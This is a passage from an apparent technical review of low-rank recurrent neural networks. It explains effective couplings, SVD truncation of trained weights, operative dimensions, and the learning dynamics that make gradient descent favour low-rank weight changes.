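In the context-dependent decision task, the influence of each signal has to change with the cue, although the weights never change. In a rank-one network, the strength with which a small signal A drives the latent variable is

E_A = (1/N) Σ_j n_j φ′(x_j) b_{A,j}

where b_A is the input vector of the signal. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, call such quantities effective couplings. The slopes φ′(x_j) depend on the current states of the units, and a context cue shifts those states. A fixed set of weights can thus have different effective couplings in different contexts.

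A single population of the kind described above cannot use this to select a signal, because the cue lowers the gain of the whole population and so shrinks E_A and E_B by the same factor. Suppose instead that half the units carry signal A, with an overlap of 1 between n and b_A and none between n and b_B, and that the other half carry signal B, with these overlaps swapped. Suppose also that the cue for context A feeds strong inputs, with a standard deviation of 5, into the units that carry signal B. Their gain falls to about 0.16, while that of the other units stays near 1, so E_A is about 0.5 and E_B about 0.08. The cue for context B does the reverse.

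Trained networks arrive at this solution. Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023), in *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, trained rank-one networks on a version of the task that rats had performed, in which either the pitch or the location of a sound mattered, depending on context. To test how many populations the networks relied on, they grouped the units by their entries in the connectivity and input vectors, then shuffled the entries within each group. Performance collapsed with fewer than three groups. Two of the three groups each passed one stimulus feature to the output in one context, and the cue for the other context pushed each of them to the flat part of its input-output curve. The third group showed no gain modulation.

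This mechanism predicts that, before the sound begins, units that will pass the relevant stimulus should fire less than they do in the other context, because they are further from saturation. Barbosa and colleagues found a similar population structure in recordings from the rats' primary auditory cortex. This supports gain modulation as an explanation of the recordings, but it does not show that the cortex has rank-one connectivity, because a cue can saturate units in a network of any rank.

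Higher rank lets a network change its selection vector, the direction of activity that it adds up over time. Zhang and colleagues distinguished this from changing how the network represents a signal. A rank-one network has only one selection vector, n, which is fixed, and in their trained rank-one networks only the representation of the signals changed between contexts. They then built a rank-three network in which each signal drives an intermediate latent variable, which in turn drives the decision variable. A signal's total effect on the decision includes the product of these two couplings, and the cue can change the second coupling without changing the signal's representation. This network also needed more than one population.

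Both networks performed the task, and their average trajectories looked alike, with the irrelevant signal clearly visible in the activity. Zhang and colleagues turned to networks with known connectivity because measurements of activity alone had failed to separate the two mechanisms in rats.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used a third design, without separate populations, for a task that required responding to stimulus A and ignoring B in one context, and the reverse in the other. They combined two of their discrimination circuits, one for each stimulus, in a rank-two network. The context cue raised the level that the irrelevant stimulus had to exceed to make the network jump to its upper state. The same input-output behaviour can therefore come from different ranks and population structures, so analysing one trained network does not show how another solves the task.

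### What the theory assumes

The equations for κ are exact if W is exactly low-rank. The version with a random part requires the low-rank part to have entries of order 1/N and to be independent of W0. In practice, the derivations also assume few input signals, because the input vectors would otherwise span many dimensions.

Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, studied a linear network in which every unit receives its own fluctuating input. The weights combine a weak random part, of strength 0.5, with a strong rank-one part in which m and n point in opposite directions, with an overlap of −10. The activity was as high-dimensional as the input, except along m, where its variance was 132 times smaller than along a random direction. This follows from the formula in the linear example. With an overlap of −10, the factor 1/(1 − overlap) is 1/11,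 so the network suppresses input along m about elevenfold.

When m and n were instead perpendicular, the overlap was zero and the singular values of W were the same as before, but one direction, partly aligned with m, now held over 40 percent of the variance. Each of the others held less than 2 percent. The recurrent weights multiplied fluctuations along n by ten and sent them along m, with no feedback to oppose them. Two matrices with the same singular values can therefore differ in whether they confine activity to a few directions, depending on the overlap. The analysis covers small deviations from a stable resting state, so it does not apply directly to networks that hold memories in several states.

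The overlaps leave much of the matrix undetermined. In the large-network theory, the part of n that is perpendicular to every m and every input vector does not affect the dynamics, and the effective connectivity omits it. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) points out that networks with identical function can therefore have different connectivity, and finds that further learning can reveal the difference.

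Networks trained without constraints may not satisfy either version of the theory. In the navigation networks of Hawes and Nolan, a low-rank core generated the main pattern of activity, but the networks also needed higher-rank components to locate the reward accurately and to handle inputs whose statistics differed from those in training. The weight change that training adds, ΔW, also becomes correlated with W0, because gradient descent computes each update from the activity that the current weights produce, and those weights include W0 from the start.

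## Full-rank weights with a low-rank working part

Deleting parts of a trained weight matrix and running the network again shows which parts the network needs. Two groups did this with tanh networks that they had trained on similar tasks, with no limit on the rank. Schuessler and colleagues deleted pieces of ΔW, the part of the weights that training had added, and their networks of 256 units still worked with only two to ten pieces left. Krause and colleagues deleted pieces of the whole matrix W, and their networks of 100 units needed more than 85 pieces. Most of this difference comes from the random initial weights W0, which W includes and ΔW does not.

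### Truncating the weight change

Schuessler and colleagues trained their networks on the two-channel flip-flop, the context-dependent decision task and pulse comparison. They used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and let it change the recurrent weights, the input vectors and the readout vectors. After training they took the SVD of ΔW, kept its k largest pieces and left W0 as it was:

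W0 + s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + … + s_k p_k q_kᵀ

They then measured the loss of the resulting network on 512 trials.

The simplest case is a network that starts without recurrent weights (g = 0), because W then consists only of ΔW. After training on the flip-flop task, two singular values were much larger than the rest, and the loss fell to zero when k reached 2. The context task needed k = 4 and pulse comparison needed k = 6. In both of these tasks, the singular values declined gradually, with the first six standing out from the tail, so they would not have shown on their own that the context task needed only four.

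Networks that start from zero therefore end up with full weight matrices that are close to low-rank, and the equations for κ describe them well. Unconstrained gradient descent found a low-rank solution to the context task, but its four pieces are more than the minimum, since Barbosa and colleagues trained rank-one networks on a version of the task.

To compare networks, Schuessler and colleagues defined the functional rank of ΔW as the k at which the loss falls below 5 percent of its initial value. At the start of training the output is near zero, so a target of 0.5 gives an error of 0.5. Because the loss is a squared error, 5 percent of it corresponds to √0.05, or 22 percent, of the initial error, which is about 0.11. An output with that error still clearly has the right sign. But the loss is averaged over trials, so on the context task a truncated network could also meet this threshold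 by being perfect on 79 trials out of 80 and giving the opposite answer on the last, where an error of 1 is four times as large as the initial error when squared. The functional rank is therefore the number of pieces that a network needs to do the task reasonably well, which may be fewer than it needs to match the original network.

Networks that started with random weights learned faster, until g became so large that their activity was chaotic and learning slowed. Their ΔW looked much like that of networks starting from zero, with a few large singular values above a tail. Averaged over five networks for each value of g, the functional rank stayed between 2 and 10 on all three tasks. It rose with g on the flip-flop task and changed less on the other two. The results were similar with plain gradient descent and when only the recurrent weights could change, although in the second case networks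 failed to converge on pulse comparison at small g.

### Why the weight change needs its own random matrix

In these networks, training changes W only slightly. The size of W0, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is g√N, or 14.4 with 256 units and g = 0.9. The size of ΔW did not grow with N. Networks with stronger random weights (larger g) solved the task with a smaller ΔW, so Schuessler and colleagues suspected that W0 amplifies the effect of ΔW.

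They tested this by shuffling the entries of W0 after training and adding the unchanged ΔW. Shuffling preserves the strength g but removes any relation between W0 and ΔW. Performance dropped sharply on all three tasks, except in networks with very weak initial weights.

The relation arises because backpropagation through time multiplies unit outputs by the sensitivities of the loss. The outputs reflect activity that has passed through W0, and the sensitivities have passed through its transpose. ΔW therefore responds to patterns that W0 generates from the input and produces patterns that W0 carries toward the readout. After the shuffle, W0 sends the same input in new random directions. In a network of 256 units, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, so ΔW picks up almost none of this activity. The direct effect of ΔW remains, but it is too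 small because training had relied on the amplification. Schuessler and colleagues calculated the size of the effect for a linear network.

This result limits the use of the theory in which W is a random matrix plus an independent low-rank part. In that theory only the strength of the random part matters, so shuffling a large W0 should make almost no difference, but here it made a large one. A functional rank of 2 therefore means that training had to add only two rank-one terms to this particular W0, not that two latent variables describe the network with W0 as background noise.

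### Truncating the whole matrix

Truncating W also removes parts of W0, which changes the matrix that ΔW depends on. Krause and colleagues truncated W in 20 networks trained on a version of the context task that required integrating the cued signal over time, and in 20 trained to generate sine waves. They required the truncated network's loss to be at most four times the original. By this criterion, the example network for sine waves needed 86 of its 100 pieces, and the one for the context task needed 88.

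Some of the gap between these figures and a functional rank below ten comes from the criteria. If training reduces the loss to 0.2 percent of its initial value, a truncated network passes the test of Schuessler and colleagues once its loss is down to 5 percent of that initial value, but it passes the test of Krause and colleagues only at 0.8 percent. The choice of criterion can greatly change the rank found even within one network. In the navigation networks of Hawes and Nolan, five pieces of W were enough for over 75 percent of the reward, but more than 99 percent required at least 224. The criteria don't explain the whole gap, because when Schuessler and colleagues applied both kinds of truncation to one gated network, with the same measure of accuracy, keeping W0 again allowed a far lower rank.

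The components that Krause and colleagues could not remove are tiny. The singular values of a large random matrix range from 0 to 2g, and in a random matrix of 100 units the smallest twelve account for only about 0.15 percent of the sum of squared weights. Training barely changed the singular values, so the figure for a trained W should be similar. Such small components can still matter in a task that requires memory. In this version of the context task, the signals lasted 750 milliseconds, or 75 time constants of a single unit. If a linear rank-one integrator had an overlap of 0.99 instead of 1, this one percent error in the feedback would shrink evidence from the beginning of the trial to 47 percent by the end.

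### A better approximation that performs worse

As k increased, the loss jumped up and down at ranks that differed between networks. It would have fallen steadily if small errors simply added up. Krause and colleagues examined one jump in detail, in a network trained on the context task. They sorted trials into eight conditions by context, correct choice and whether the two signals agreed, and focused on two conditions with the same context but opposite choices.

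With 60 pieces, the truncated network closely followed the original. Its average trajectories started in the middle of the state space and ended on the right for one choice and on the left for the other. With 61 pieces, both trajectories ended on the left, so the network gave the wrong answer for one of the choices and the loss rose sharply.

To find the cause, Krause and colleagues started both truncated networks at slow points of the original network and let them run briefly without input or noise. The two behaved clearly differently only in the region the state crosses at the start of a trial. That small difference sent the state toward the wrong endpoint, and the dynamics elsewhere could not bring it back.

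It seems odd that adding a genuine piece of W should do harm. When the network is in a given state, the missing recurrent input is

s₆₁p₆₁(q₆₁ᵀφ(x)) + … + s₁₀₀p₁₀₀(q₁₀₀ᵀφ(x))

The vectors p are perpendicular to each other, so adding a piece never makes this error longer, but it can increase the error's component along a particular direction. Suppose that pieces 61 and 62 push the state by 0.1 each, along p₆₁ and p₆₂, and that the direction separating the two choices is at 45 degrees to both p₆₁ and −p₆₂. In the full network, the two pushes along that direction, +0.07 and −0.07, cancel, so leaving out both pieces causes no error in that direction. Adding only piece 61 reduces the total error from 0.14 to 0.1, but the state now drifts by 0.07 toward one of the two choices. At the start of a trial, when the two trajectories are still close together, this drift can decide the outcome.

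### Finding the directions a network uses

The size of a piece therefore does not predict its importance, and because of the jumps the loss is a poor guide too. Krause and colleagues turned to the effect that removing a direction has on the next state of the network. They called the directions with the largest effects operative dimensions. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose sampling locations, which are states that the network passes through while doing the task. Krause and colleagues averaged the trajectories over trials of the same condition, to remove the noise, and took points at regular intervals along them, 120 for the context task and 121 for sine waves.
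2. For a vector a of length one, remove from W everything it writes along a. The reduced matrix is Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW).
3. Start at a sampling location y and compute the next state twice, once with W and once with Ŵ. The distance between the two results is Δf. Find the a that makes Δf largest, then the best a perpendicular to it, and so on. These are the local operative dimensions at y.
4. Multiply each local dimension by its Δf and make the results the columns of one matrix, L. The SVD of L gives directions d₁, d₂, … that summarize all locations, in order of importance.
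5. Rebuild the weights from the first k of these, as d₁(d₁ᵀW) + … + d_k(d_kᵀW), and run the network.

In a vanilla network, step 3 needs no search. The leak and the external input are the same in both computations and cancel, which leaves

Δf = (Δt/τ) |aᵀWφ(y)|

This is largest when a points along Wφ(y), the recurrent input at that location, and zero when a is perpendicular to it. Each location therefore contributes one direction, and the columns of L are the recurrent inputs at all the locations, multiplied by Δt/τ. The operative dimensions are the directions along which the recurrent input is largest over the task.

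Truncating the 3-by-3 matrix from the first section discarded its whole response to the unit outputs (−2, 2, 1). The algorithm instead finds that response first, because the network produces nothing else in that state.

These directions are "column" dimensions, which concern the patterns that W writes. One can also remove a direction from what W reads, using Ŵ = W − (Wa)aᵀ. The effect on the next state is then

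Δf = (Δt/τ) |Wa| |aᵀφ(y)|

A "row" dimension a of this kind matters only if the activity has a component along a and W responds to that component. The best a balances the size of the component against the strength of W's response. One location in state space can supply several such directions, and Krause and colleagues had to search for them numerically.

### What the operative dimensions found

On average over 20 networks per task, 15 column dimensions or 27 row dimensions were enough to match the original network on the context task under the same fourfold criterion. The sine-wave task took 29 column or 41 row dimensions. The reduced networks reproduced the trajectories of the full state as well as the output. Most operative dimensions were nearly perpendicular to the largest pieces of W, which explains why truncation had missed them.

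The loss changed smoothly as k grew, without the sudden jumps seen with truncation, but adding the first few dimensions often made performance worse. These dimensions mattered mostly for states late in the trial, and a network with only them could not sustain the dynamics required earlier.

A matrix rebuilt from 15 column dimensions has rank 15, so one could write the network's dynamics as 15 latent equations instead of 100 and still retain the network's own solution to the task. However, the rank-one networks have only one latent variable, and nobody can plot a flow in 15 dimensions. The method identifies the part of W that the network uses, but it does not explain how that part works.

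Some of that work can be done by choosing the sampling locations selectively. Krause and colleagues computed a separate set of dimensions from each context's trials. The two sets were only weakly aligned, and a network rebuilt from the dimensions of one context performed poorly in the other. When they split the trials by choice instead, the two sets overlapped more, and dimensions from one choice worked comparatively well for the other. This matches the fixed-point analysis of such networks, which finds one line attractor per context, with the two choices at opposite ends of the line. The weights of individual units showed no such division.

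### What the count depends on

The algorithm guarantees a good approximation only at the sampling locations, and Krause and colleagues called their choice of locations somewhat arbitrary. Random locations gave much poorer performance with the same number of dimensions. Sampling too few points along the right trajectories also reduced the quality, more so for the sine-wave networks than for the context networks. Averaging several trajectories may produce states that no single trial visits, in which case the algorithm uses dimensions to approximate a region the network never uses and approximates a region it does use less well. Adding or moving locations and checking whether the rebuilt network improves is a partial remedy.

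The dimension of the activity also limits the number of operative dimensions. Every column dimension is a combination of vectors Wφ(x), so if the unit outputs stay within D dimensions, there can be at most D column dimensions, however the network acquired its weights. Krause and colleagues derived this bound, which is closely related to the earlier argument that the matrix WP reproduces the same trajectories as W. A small number of operative dimensions therefore does not show that training built a low-rank core. The activity in these networks was low-dimensional before training began, and Krause and colleagues could find a small sufficient set of dimensions at every stage of training they examined. When the network had to produce more sine waves at once, the dimension of the activity and the number of operative dimensions rose together. The results about which directions the network uses,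 such as the separation by context, are more informative.

*Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (Dräger, 2026) reports a later deletion experiment in different coordinates, those of the Schur decomposition. This decomposition rewrites W in perpendicular directions so that the eigenvalues appear on the diagonal and all remaining entries are one-way couplings from one direction to another. Dräger put the directions with the largest eigenvalues in a leading group, deleted one block of couplings at a time and left the input and readout weights unchanged. Error was the share of the target's variance that the output failed to explain, which is 0 for a perfect output and 1 for a constant output at the target's average. Each of the three tasks had three trained networks of 64 tanh units, whose average error before deletion was about 0.01 or less.

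| Task | Increase in error without couplings into the leading group | Increase in error without couplings among the other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Three-channel flip-flop | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Sine waves | 1.73 | 2.08 |

Couplings inside the leading group hardly mattered for the flip-flop and sine waves. On a fourth task, repeating a stored sequence, one 72-unit network kept perfect accuracy without the couplings among the other directions, although removing those couplings had ruined the sine waves. Its accuracy fell to 0.64 without the couplings into the leading group. A different network, trained under a constraint on its weights, had almost no couplings into the leading group.

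Dräger found no type of coupling that was safe to remove in every network. The experiments also could not distinguish a harmless block with no role in the computation from one that merely acted on directions the activity never entered. Deletion tests in general have this limit, because they show only what a network needs on the test inputs. Each test also covers only one trained network. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, point out that conventional training finds one solution from a vast space of solutions to the same task. A count of 15 or 88 therefore describes one solution, and another network that performs equally well may have a different count.

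### Weights that stay in a fixed subspace

The tests so far have compared W0 only with W at the end of training, so a low-rank ΔW doesn't show what path the weights took. The vectors m and n could turn through many directions during training, so that ΔW has rank one after every update even though the updates together span a large part of the weight space.

Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick (2023), in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, examined the whole path. They stacked the weight matrices from successive trials into a three-dimensional array, or tensor, with N rows, N columns and one layer per trial. The tensor has rank R if R fixed pairs of vectors are enough for all its layers. The weights on trial j are then

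W(j) = c₁(j) m₁n₁ᵀ + … + c_R(j) m_R n_Rᵀ

where only the strengths c change with learning. The weights move within an R-dimensional subspace of a space with N² dimensions, and on every trial the network state stays in the same subspace, spanned by the vectors m and the input vectors.

Rescaling a few fixed pieces can still change what a network does. In an example with two tanh units and one piece, smoothly increasing the strength c raises the overlap past 1, which gives the network two stable states and so a memory.

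To see whether learning follows this pattern, Pellegrino and colleagues trained a network with unconstrained weights to push a simulated hand toward a target. After learning to reach normally, the network completed 50 normal trials, 100 trials with an added force perpendicular to the hand's motion and proportional to its speed, and 100 trials without the force. Gradient descent updated the weights throughout the last 200 trials.

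The initial training changed the weights by a matrix of rank 3. The much smaller updates during adaptation to the force formed a tensor of rank 2. Their vectors spanned different directions from those of the initial training, so the two together need at most five components. Pellegrino and colleagues then fitted networks of low tensor rank to the activity alone. The unexplained variance stopped falling at rank 5, which matched the count from the weights. During adaptation, both the fitted and the true weights developed complex eigenvalues, which produce the rotation in the activity that counters the sideways force.

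The evidence for a fixed subspace is strongest for the adaptation period. For the initial training, Pellegrino and colleagues compared only the first and last weights, and a rank-3 difference between them does not establish the path the weights took. The new directions during adaptation suggest that a network can leave its old subspace when the task changes. They proved an upper limit on the tensor rank for linear networks, so for tanh networks the result is an observation.

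They also fitted the model to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of a macaque that learned the same kind of reach. With five components, it predicted held-out data about as well as a network whose weights could vary freely from trial to trial. But the freely varying network explained only about 5 percent more of the variance than one with constant weights, so the evidence for low-rank learning in the cortex comes from that small difference. The fit also assumed that inputs to the recorded neurons depend only on trial type, so it attributes any gradual change within a trial type to the weights. Pellegrino and colleagues acknowledged that, without this assumption, external input to a set of unconnected neurons could explain any recording.

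The table lists what each of these tests measured in trained vanilla networks.

| Quantity | Test | Result | Low-rank or low-dimensional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity x, 100 units | Principal components for 95 percent of the variance (Krause and colleagues) | Fewer than 10 | Yes, and already before training |
| Whole matrix W, 100 units | Keep the largest pieces of its SVD; loss at most four times the original (Krause and colleagues) | 88 for the context task, 86 for sine waves | No |
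| Part of W in use, 100 units | Keep operative dimensions; same criterion (Krause and colleagues) | 15 columns or 27 rows for the context task; 29 or 41 for sine waves | Yes, at the sampled states |
| Weight change ΔW, 256 units | Keep its largest pieces and all of W0; loss below 5 percent of the initial value (Schuessler and colleagues) | 2 to 10 | Yes, together with the original W0 |
| Weight updates during adaptation to a force | Tensor decomposition of the updates (Pellegrino and colleagues) | 2 components, in addition to 3 from earlier training | Yes, in fixed directions |

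## Why gradient descent finds low-rank changes, and when it does not

Nothing in ordinary training limits the rank of ΔW, yet two to ten pieces of it were enough on each task that Schuessler and colleagues tried. Their explanation rests on four premises:

1. Every gradient update is a sum of outer products.
2. The vectors in those products come from a small pool: the input and readout vectors, and whatever W0 turns them into.
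3. Some of the pieces that this pool allows grow much faster than others during training.
4. The fastest pieces already solve the task, so the error vanishes and training stops before the slow ones have grown.

The first premise follows from backpropagation through time and holds for any vanilla network. By itself it allows almost any rank, because 32 trials of 100 steps each give 3,200 outer products, and a full-rank weight matrix for 256 units needs only 256. The low rank must come from the other three premises, which Schuessler and colleagues derived for a linear network with one input and one output.

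### A linear network that starts from zero

Let φ(x) = x, hold the input at u = 1, and require the output to reach a target ẑ by the end of a long trial. The state comes to rest where −x + Wx + b = 0, so the output is

z = wᵀ(1 − W)⁻¹ b

where 1 stands for the identity matrix. The vectors b and w are random, have length one and stay fixed. In a large network they are nearly perpendicular. Gradient descent changes only W, in small steps, to reduce the loss ½(ẑ − z)².

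A small change dW alters the output by wᵀ(1 − W)⁻¹ dW (1 − W)⁻¹ b. The factor to the right of dW is the resting state. The factor to the left measures how much a push on each unit would change the output. The gradient is the outer product of the two:

dW/dℓ = (ẑ − z) (1 − Wᵀ)⁻¹ w bᵀ (1 − Wᵀ)⁻¹

Here ℓ is the learning time, the number of updates multiplied by the step size. At W = 0 the first update is proportional to ẑ w bᵀ, a matrix of rank one. Setting W = ẑ w bᵀ would be enough for the task. The input drives the state along b, the recurrent weights convert this into activity of size ẑ along w, and the readout reads that activity. There is no feedback because b and w do not overlap.

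Once W contains the term w bᵀ, its transpose contains b wᵀ, so the vectors in the next update are mixtures of w and b. The update therefore also adds the products w wᵀ, b bᵀ and b wᵀ. No third direction can enter, so the rank of ΔW never exceeds two.

Even the second piece hardly appears. The terms w wᵀ and b bᵀ grow as ℓ², but at that order they only rotate the two vectors of the existing piece:

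(w + εb)(b + εw)ᵀ = w bᵀ + ε(w wᵀ + b bᵀ) + ε² b wᵀ

A second component of ΔW appears only at third order in the learning time ℓ, with singular value s₂ ≈ ẑ³ℓ³/12. For a target of ẑ = 0.5, the formulas of Schuessler and colleagues give a first singular value about 4,600 times the second at ℓ = 0.1 and 39 times the second at ℓ = 1, which is roughly when training ends. The ratio at ℓ = 1 is rough because the formulas are expansions for short learning times. In simulations with 1024 units, one singular value dominated, and truncating ΔW to rank one did not increase the loss.

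### Starting from random weights

With random initial weights, the resting state before training is Bb, where B = (1 − W0)⁻¹. It can be written out as

Bb = b + W0 b + W0² b + …

The terms b, W0b, W0²b, … that sum to Bb are nearly perpendicular, and each multiplication by W0 scales the squared length by g². The squared length of Bb is therefore approximately 1 + g² + g⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − g²) if g is below 1. The first update, ẑ (Bᵀw)(Bb)ᵀ, has rank one even though W0 has full rank, because W0 only changes the two vectors in the outer product from w and b to Bᵀw and Bb.

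Those vectors are longer, which makes the gradient larger by a factor of 1/(1 − g²). W0 also amplifies the effect of ΔW on the output, so the ΔW that solves the task is smaller by the same factor. Together the two effects shorten the learning time by

(1 − g²)²

which is 0.41 at g = 0.6 and 0.036 at g = 0.9. This is a first-order estimate, but the simulated learning times followed it well.

By the same calculation, shuffling W0 reduces the output to (1 − g²)² of its target. At g = 0.6, the output is 41 percent of its target and the loss returns to 35 percent of its initial value. Simulated networks agreed only qualitatively, with larger deviations for larger targets.

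ΔW is no longer limited to rank two, because products such as BBᵀw add new directions. But the second singular value still grows only as ℓ³. So in a network that starts from random weights, ΔW is low-rank because training ends early, and higher ranks remain possible.

Some tasks need the larger pool. Schuessler and colleagues trained a linear network to produce a cosine wave after a starting pulse, with b and w set to the same vector. An oscillation requires a pair of complex eigenvalues, so the connectivity must have rank at least two. Learning failed when the initial connectivity was zero, because the pool then held only one vector. It succeeded with g = 0.4 or 0.8.

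The fourth premise can also fail if the gradient steps are too large. When an eigenvalue of W approaches 1, the inverse (1 − W)⁻¹ grows without limit, and so does the gradient. With a target of 4 and g = 0.8, an eigenvalue crossed 1 and learning broke down.

### Learning to remember

The output in that task depends only on where the state comes to rest, so the network has nothing to remember. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, analysed a task that requires memory. The input is white noise, and the output must be a running total in which each past input fades at rate c*. An input from t time units ago should count e^(−c*t). The network actually gives it the weight

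f(t) = (1/N) wᵀ e^(−(1−W)t) b

which is called the filter. Averaged over the noise, the loss is the squared difference between the two filters, added up over all delays. Gradient descent changes b, w and W together, and the scale g applies to the initial values of all three.

If g is small, learning has two phases. At first the output is close to zero, b grows at a rate proportional to w, and w grows at a rate proportional to b. Their sum therefore grows exponentially while their difference decays, until w and b point in the same direction. Meanwhile W gains a multiple of w bᵀ. Because w and b overlap, this term feeds back into itself and has an eigenvalue that moves out of the disk filled by the eigenvalues of W0. The time this takes depends only weakly on g. For c* = 0.2, reducing g from 0.2 to 0.02 lengthens it by a factor of 1.7.

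In the second phase the gradient acts only along the shared direction, and two numbers describe the network. One is a, the size of the input and readout vectors along that direction. The two vectors have equal size because gradient descent conserves the difference of their squares, which starts near zero. The other is c, which is 1 minus the escaped eigenvalue. The filter is then a²e^(−ct), and Bordelon and colleagues derived

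dc/dℓ = a² [a²/(2c²) − 2/(c + c*)²]

da/dℓ = −a [a²/c − 2/(c + c*)]

In each bracket, the first term comes from the size of the network's own filter and reduces that size. The second comes from the filter's match with the target and makes the filter stronger and longer-lasting. Both rates are zero at a = 1 and c = c*, where the filter equals the target.

With c* = 0.2, a rises at a rate of 0.77 and c falls at 0.37 when a = 0.5 and c = 0.9. When a = 1 and c = 0.5, a is still rising and c falls at 2.1. The vectors thus grow past their final size while the memory is still too short, then shrink back. The predicted eigenvalue trajectory closely matched that of a simulated 250-unit network.

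These equations also produce a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement. If a is fixed at 1 and the target is a perfect memory (c* close to 0), the first equation becomes dc/dℓ = −3/(2c²). Starting from c = 1, c takes 87.5 percent of the learning time to fall to 0.5 and the remaining 12.5 percent to reach zero.

### When the random weights already contain the answer

Training of this kind, which reorganizes the recurrent weights around the task, is called rich learning. In lazy learning, the weights hardly change and the network reuses the dynamics it had before training. For the fading total, Bordelon and colleagues found the exact boundary between rich and lazy learning in the limit of an infinitely large network.

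An input that has passed through W0 n times contributes a response proportional to gⁿtⁿe^(−t)/n!. The target can be written with the same functions:

e^(−c*t) = e^(−t) [1 + (1 − c*)t + (1 − c*)²t²/2! + …]

To build the target from the existing responses, training must therefore multiply the n-th response by a factor proportional to ((1 − c*)/g)ⁿ. These factors shrink with n if 1 − c* lies between −g and g. Otherwise they grow without limit, and no small weight change can supply them. The condition for lazy learning is thus

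1 − g < c* < 1 + g

The condition is that the eigenvalue the task requires, 1 − c*, already lies within the disk of random eigenvalues. It is the same whether training adjusts only the readout or all the weights, and it applies when g is below 1. Bordelon and colleagues simulated one case that meets the condition and one that does not.

| | Rich | Lazy |
|---|---|---|
| Target decay rate c* | 0.2 | 0.3 |
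| Initialization strength g | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Eigenvalue the task requires | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Decay rates open to lazy learning | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.02 to 1.98 |
| Factor per pass, (1 − c*)/g | 4 | 0.71 |
| Eigenvalues after training | One moved from the disk to about 0.8 | None moved visibly |

The lazy network solves the task by combining the many time scales of W0. No eigenvalue is separate from the rest, so no single latent variable holds the running total. In networks of 250 units the boundary was gradual, and the relative change in the recurrent weights rose as the required eigenvalue passed g.

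For a fading oscillation with frequency ω, the condition becomes √((1 − c*)² + ω²) < g. With c* = 0.1 and ω = 1, the left side is about 1.35, so a stable network cannot learn this target lazily. Training from small weights produced two escaped eigenvalues. At g = 0.05, they appeared one after the other on the negative real axis, collided, and continued as a complex pair. Bordelon and colleagues could not predict the escape, but a two-unit model reproduced the rest of the training when they placed two eigenvalues outside the disk by hand at the start. When the target combined three decay rates, the eigenvalues collided and separated repeatedly, which the theory did not cover.

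### A high-rank solution to the same task

The task does not require a low-rank network, even though a single fading total needs only one variable. Bordelon and colleagues give a counterexample in which unit 1 receives the input and passes it to unit 2, which passes it to unit 3, and so on down a chain with no feedback. The recurrent matrix has N − 1 equal singular values, so its rank is N − 1, and truncation has no small components to discard.

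Each unit responds later than the one before it, and the readout combines these delayed responses to approximate the target. With the best choice of readout, the loss is

L = (1/(2c*)) [(1 − c*)/(1 + c*)]^(2N)

For c* = 0.2, a chain of 10 units reduces the loss to 0.03 percent of its value at zero output, and 50 units bring it below 10⁻¹⁶. Longer memories need longer chains, so with c* = 0.01 it takes 173 units to reduce the loss to 0.1 percent. A rank-one network can match the same target exactly with one latent variable.

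The chain never reaches a loss of exactly zero, but it can reach any accuracy needed in practice. So the task does not require low rank, and the lazy network also solves it without an escaped eigenvalue. The tendency toward low rank comes from gradient descent combined with small, unstructured initial weights. How structured initial weights would change the outcome is still unknown.

### Low rank after long, noisy training

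Under the fourth premise, low rank depends on when training stops. Real training is noisy and often continues after the loss is small, which could give the slower pieces time to grow. In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) considered training in which every update adds random noise and slightly shrinks the weights. They calculated the state of the network after the statistics of its weights have stopped changing, so their result does not depend on stopping early.

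They compared a recurrent network, which uses the same W in every layer when unfolded in time, with an ordinary deep network, which has a separate matrix for each layer. For a task with input at the first step and a target only at the last, the outcome depends on the strength of the learning signal,

S = y² / (v_b v_w g^(2(T−2)))

where y is the target, T is the number of steps, and v_b and v_w set the variance of the input and readout weights. Here g is the scale to which the shrinkage confines the recurrent weights. When the noise is weak, it plays the same role as the initialization strength.

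Below a critical value of S, the two architectures represent the inputs identically, and the states at different steps are uncorrelated. Above it, the recurrent network's states align across time, and W gains an eigenvalue outside the random disk. Just above the threshold, the alignment grows as the square root of the distance from it. The deep network has no such transition. A strong target requires a large final state. In the recurrent network, one change to W can help produce that state by amplifying the same direction at every step. Aligned states give a deep network no such advantage because each layer has its own matrix.

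Small weights strongly favour the transition. With eight steps, halving g multiplies S by 4,096. This agrees with the finding of Bordelon and colleagues that an eigenvalue escapes from small initial weights, but it also implies that a weak target may leave no low-rank structure to find.

Both architectures learned to separate the classes on this task, so the escaped eigenvalue made little difference to their answers. It mattered when the target was a whole sequence. Bauer and colleagues trained the recurrent network and the deep network on a sine wave, with targets at only some of the time steps. The recurrent network developed the pair of eigenvalues that generates the rotation and filled in the missing steps. The deep network returned to zero at those steps, even though it can represent everything the recurrent network can.

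Their theory describes the result of training but not how training reaches it, and it replaces the noise of ordinary stochastic gradient descent with independent random noise. It also allows more than one solution. Without a leak, a recurrent network can flip the sign of its state at every step and do equally well on the task with a single final target. Bauer and colleagues excluded this solution by starting training with a small leak and gradually removing it.

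### Which steps need a linear network

A squashing function such as tanh turns the state (1, 2) into the output (0.76, 0.96), which points in a different direction. Backpropagation also multiplies each unit's sensitivity by the function's slope at that unit's state. The vectors in the updates therefore leave the span of b, w and their products with W0.

The limit of rank two, the third-order growth of the second singular value, the factor (1 − g²)², the two equations for a and c, and the boundary for lazy learning are proved only for linear networks. For tanh networks, the low rank of ΔW has been measured, on tasks with few inputs and outputs, but not proved. The general equations of Bauer and colleagues allow a nonlinearity, and the transition also appeared in nonlinear networks, but their explicit solution covers only linear networks with four steps.

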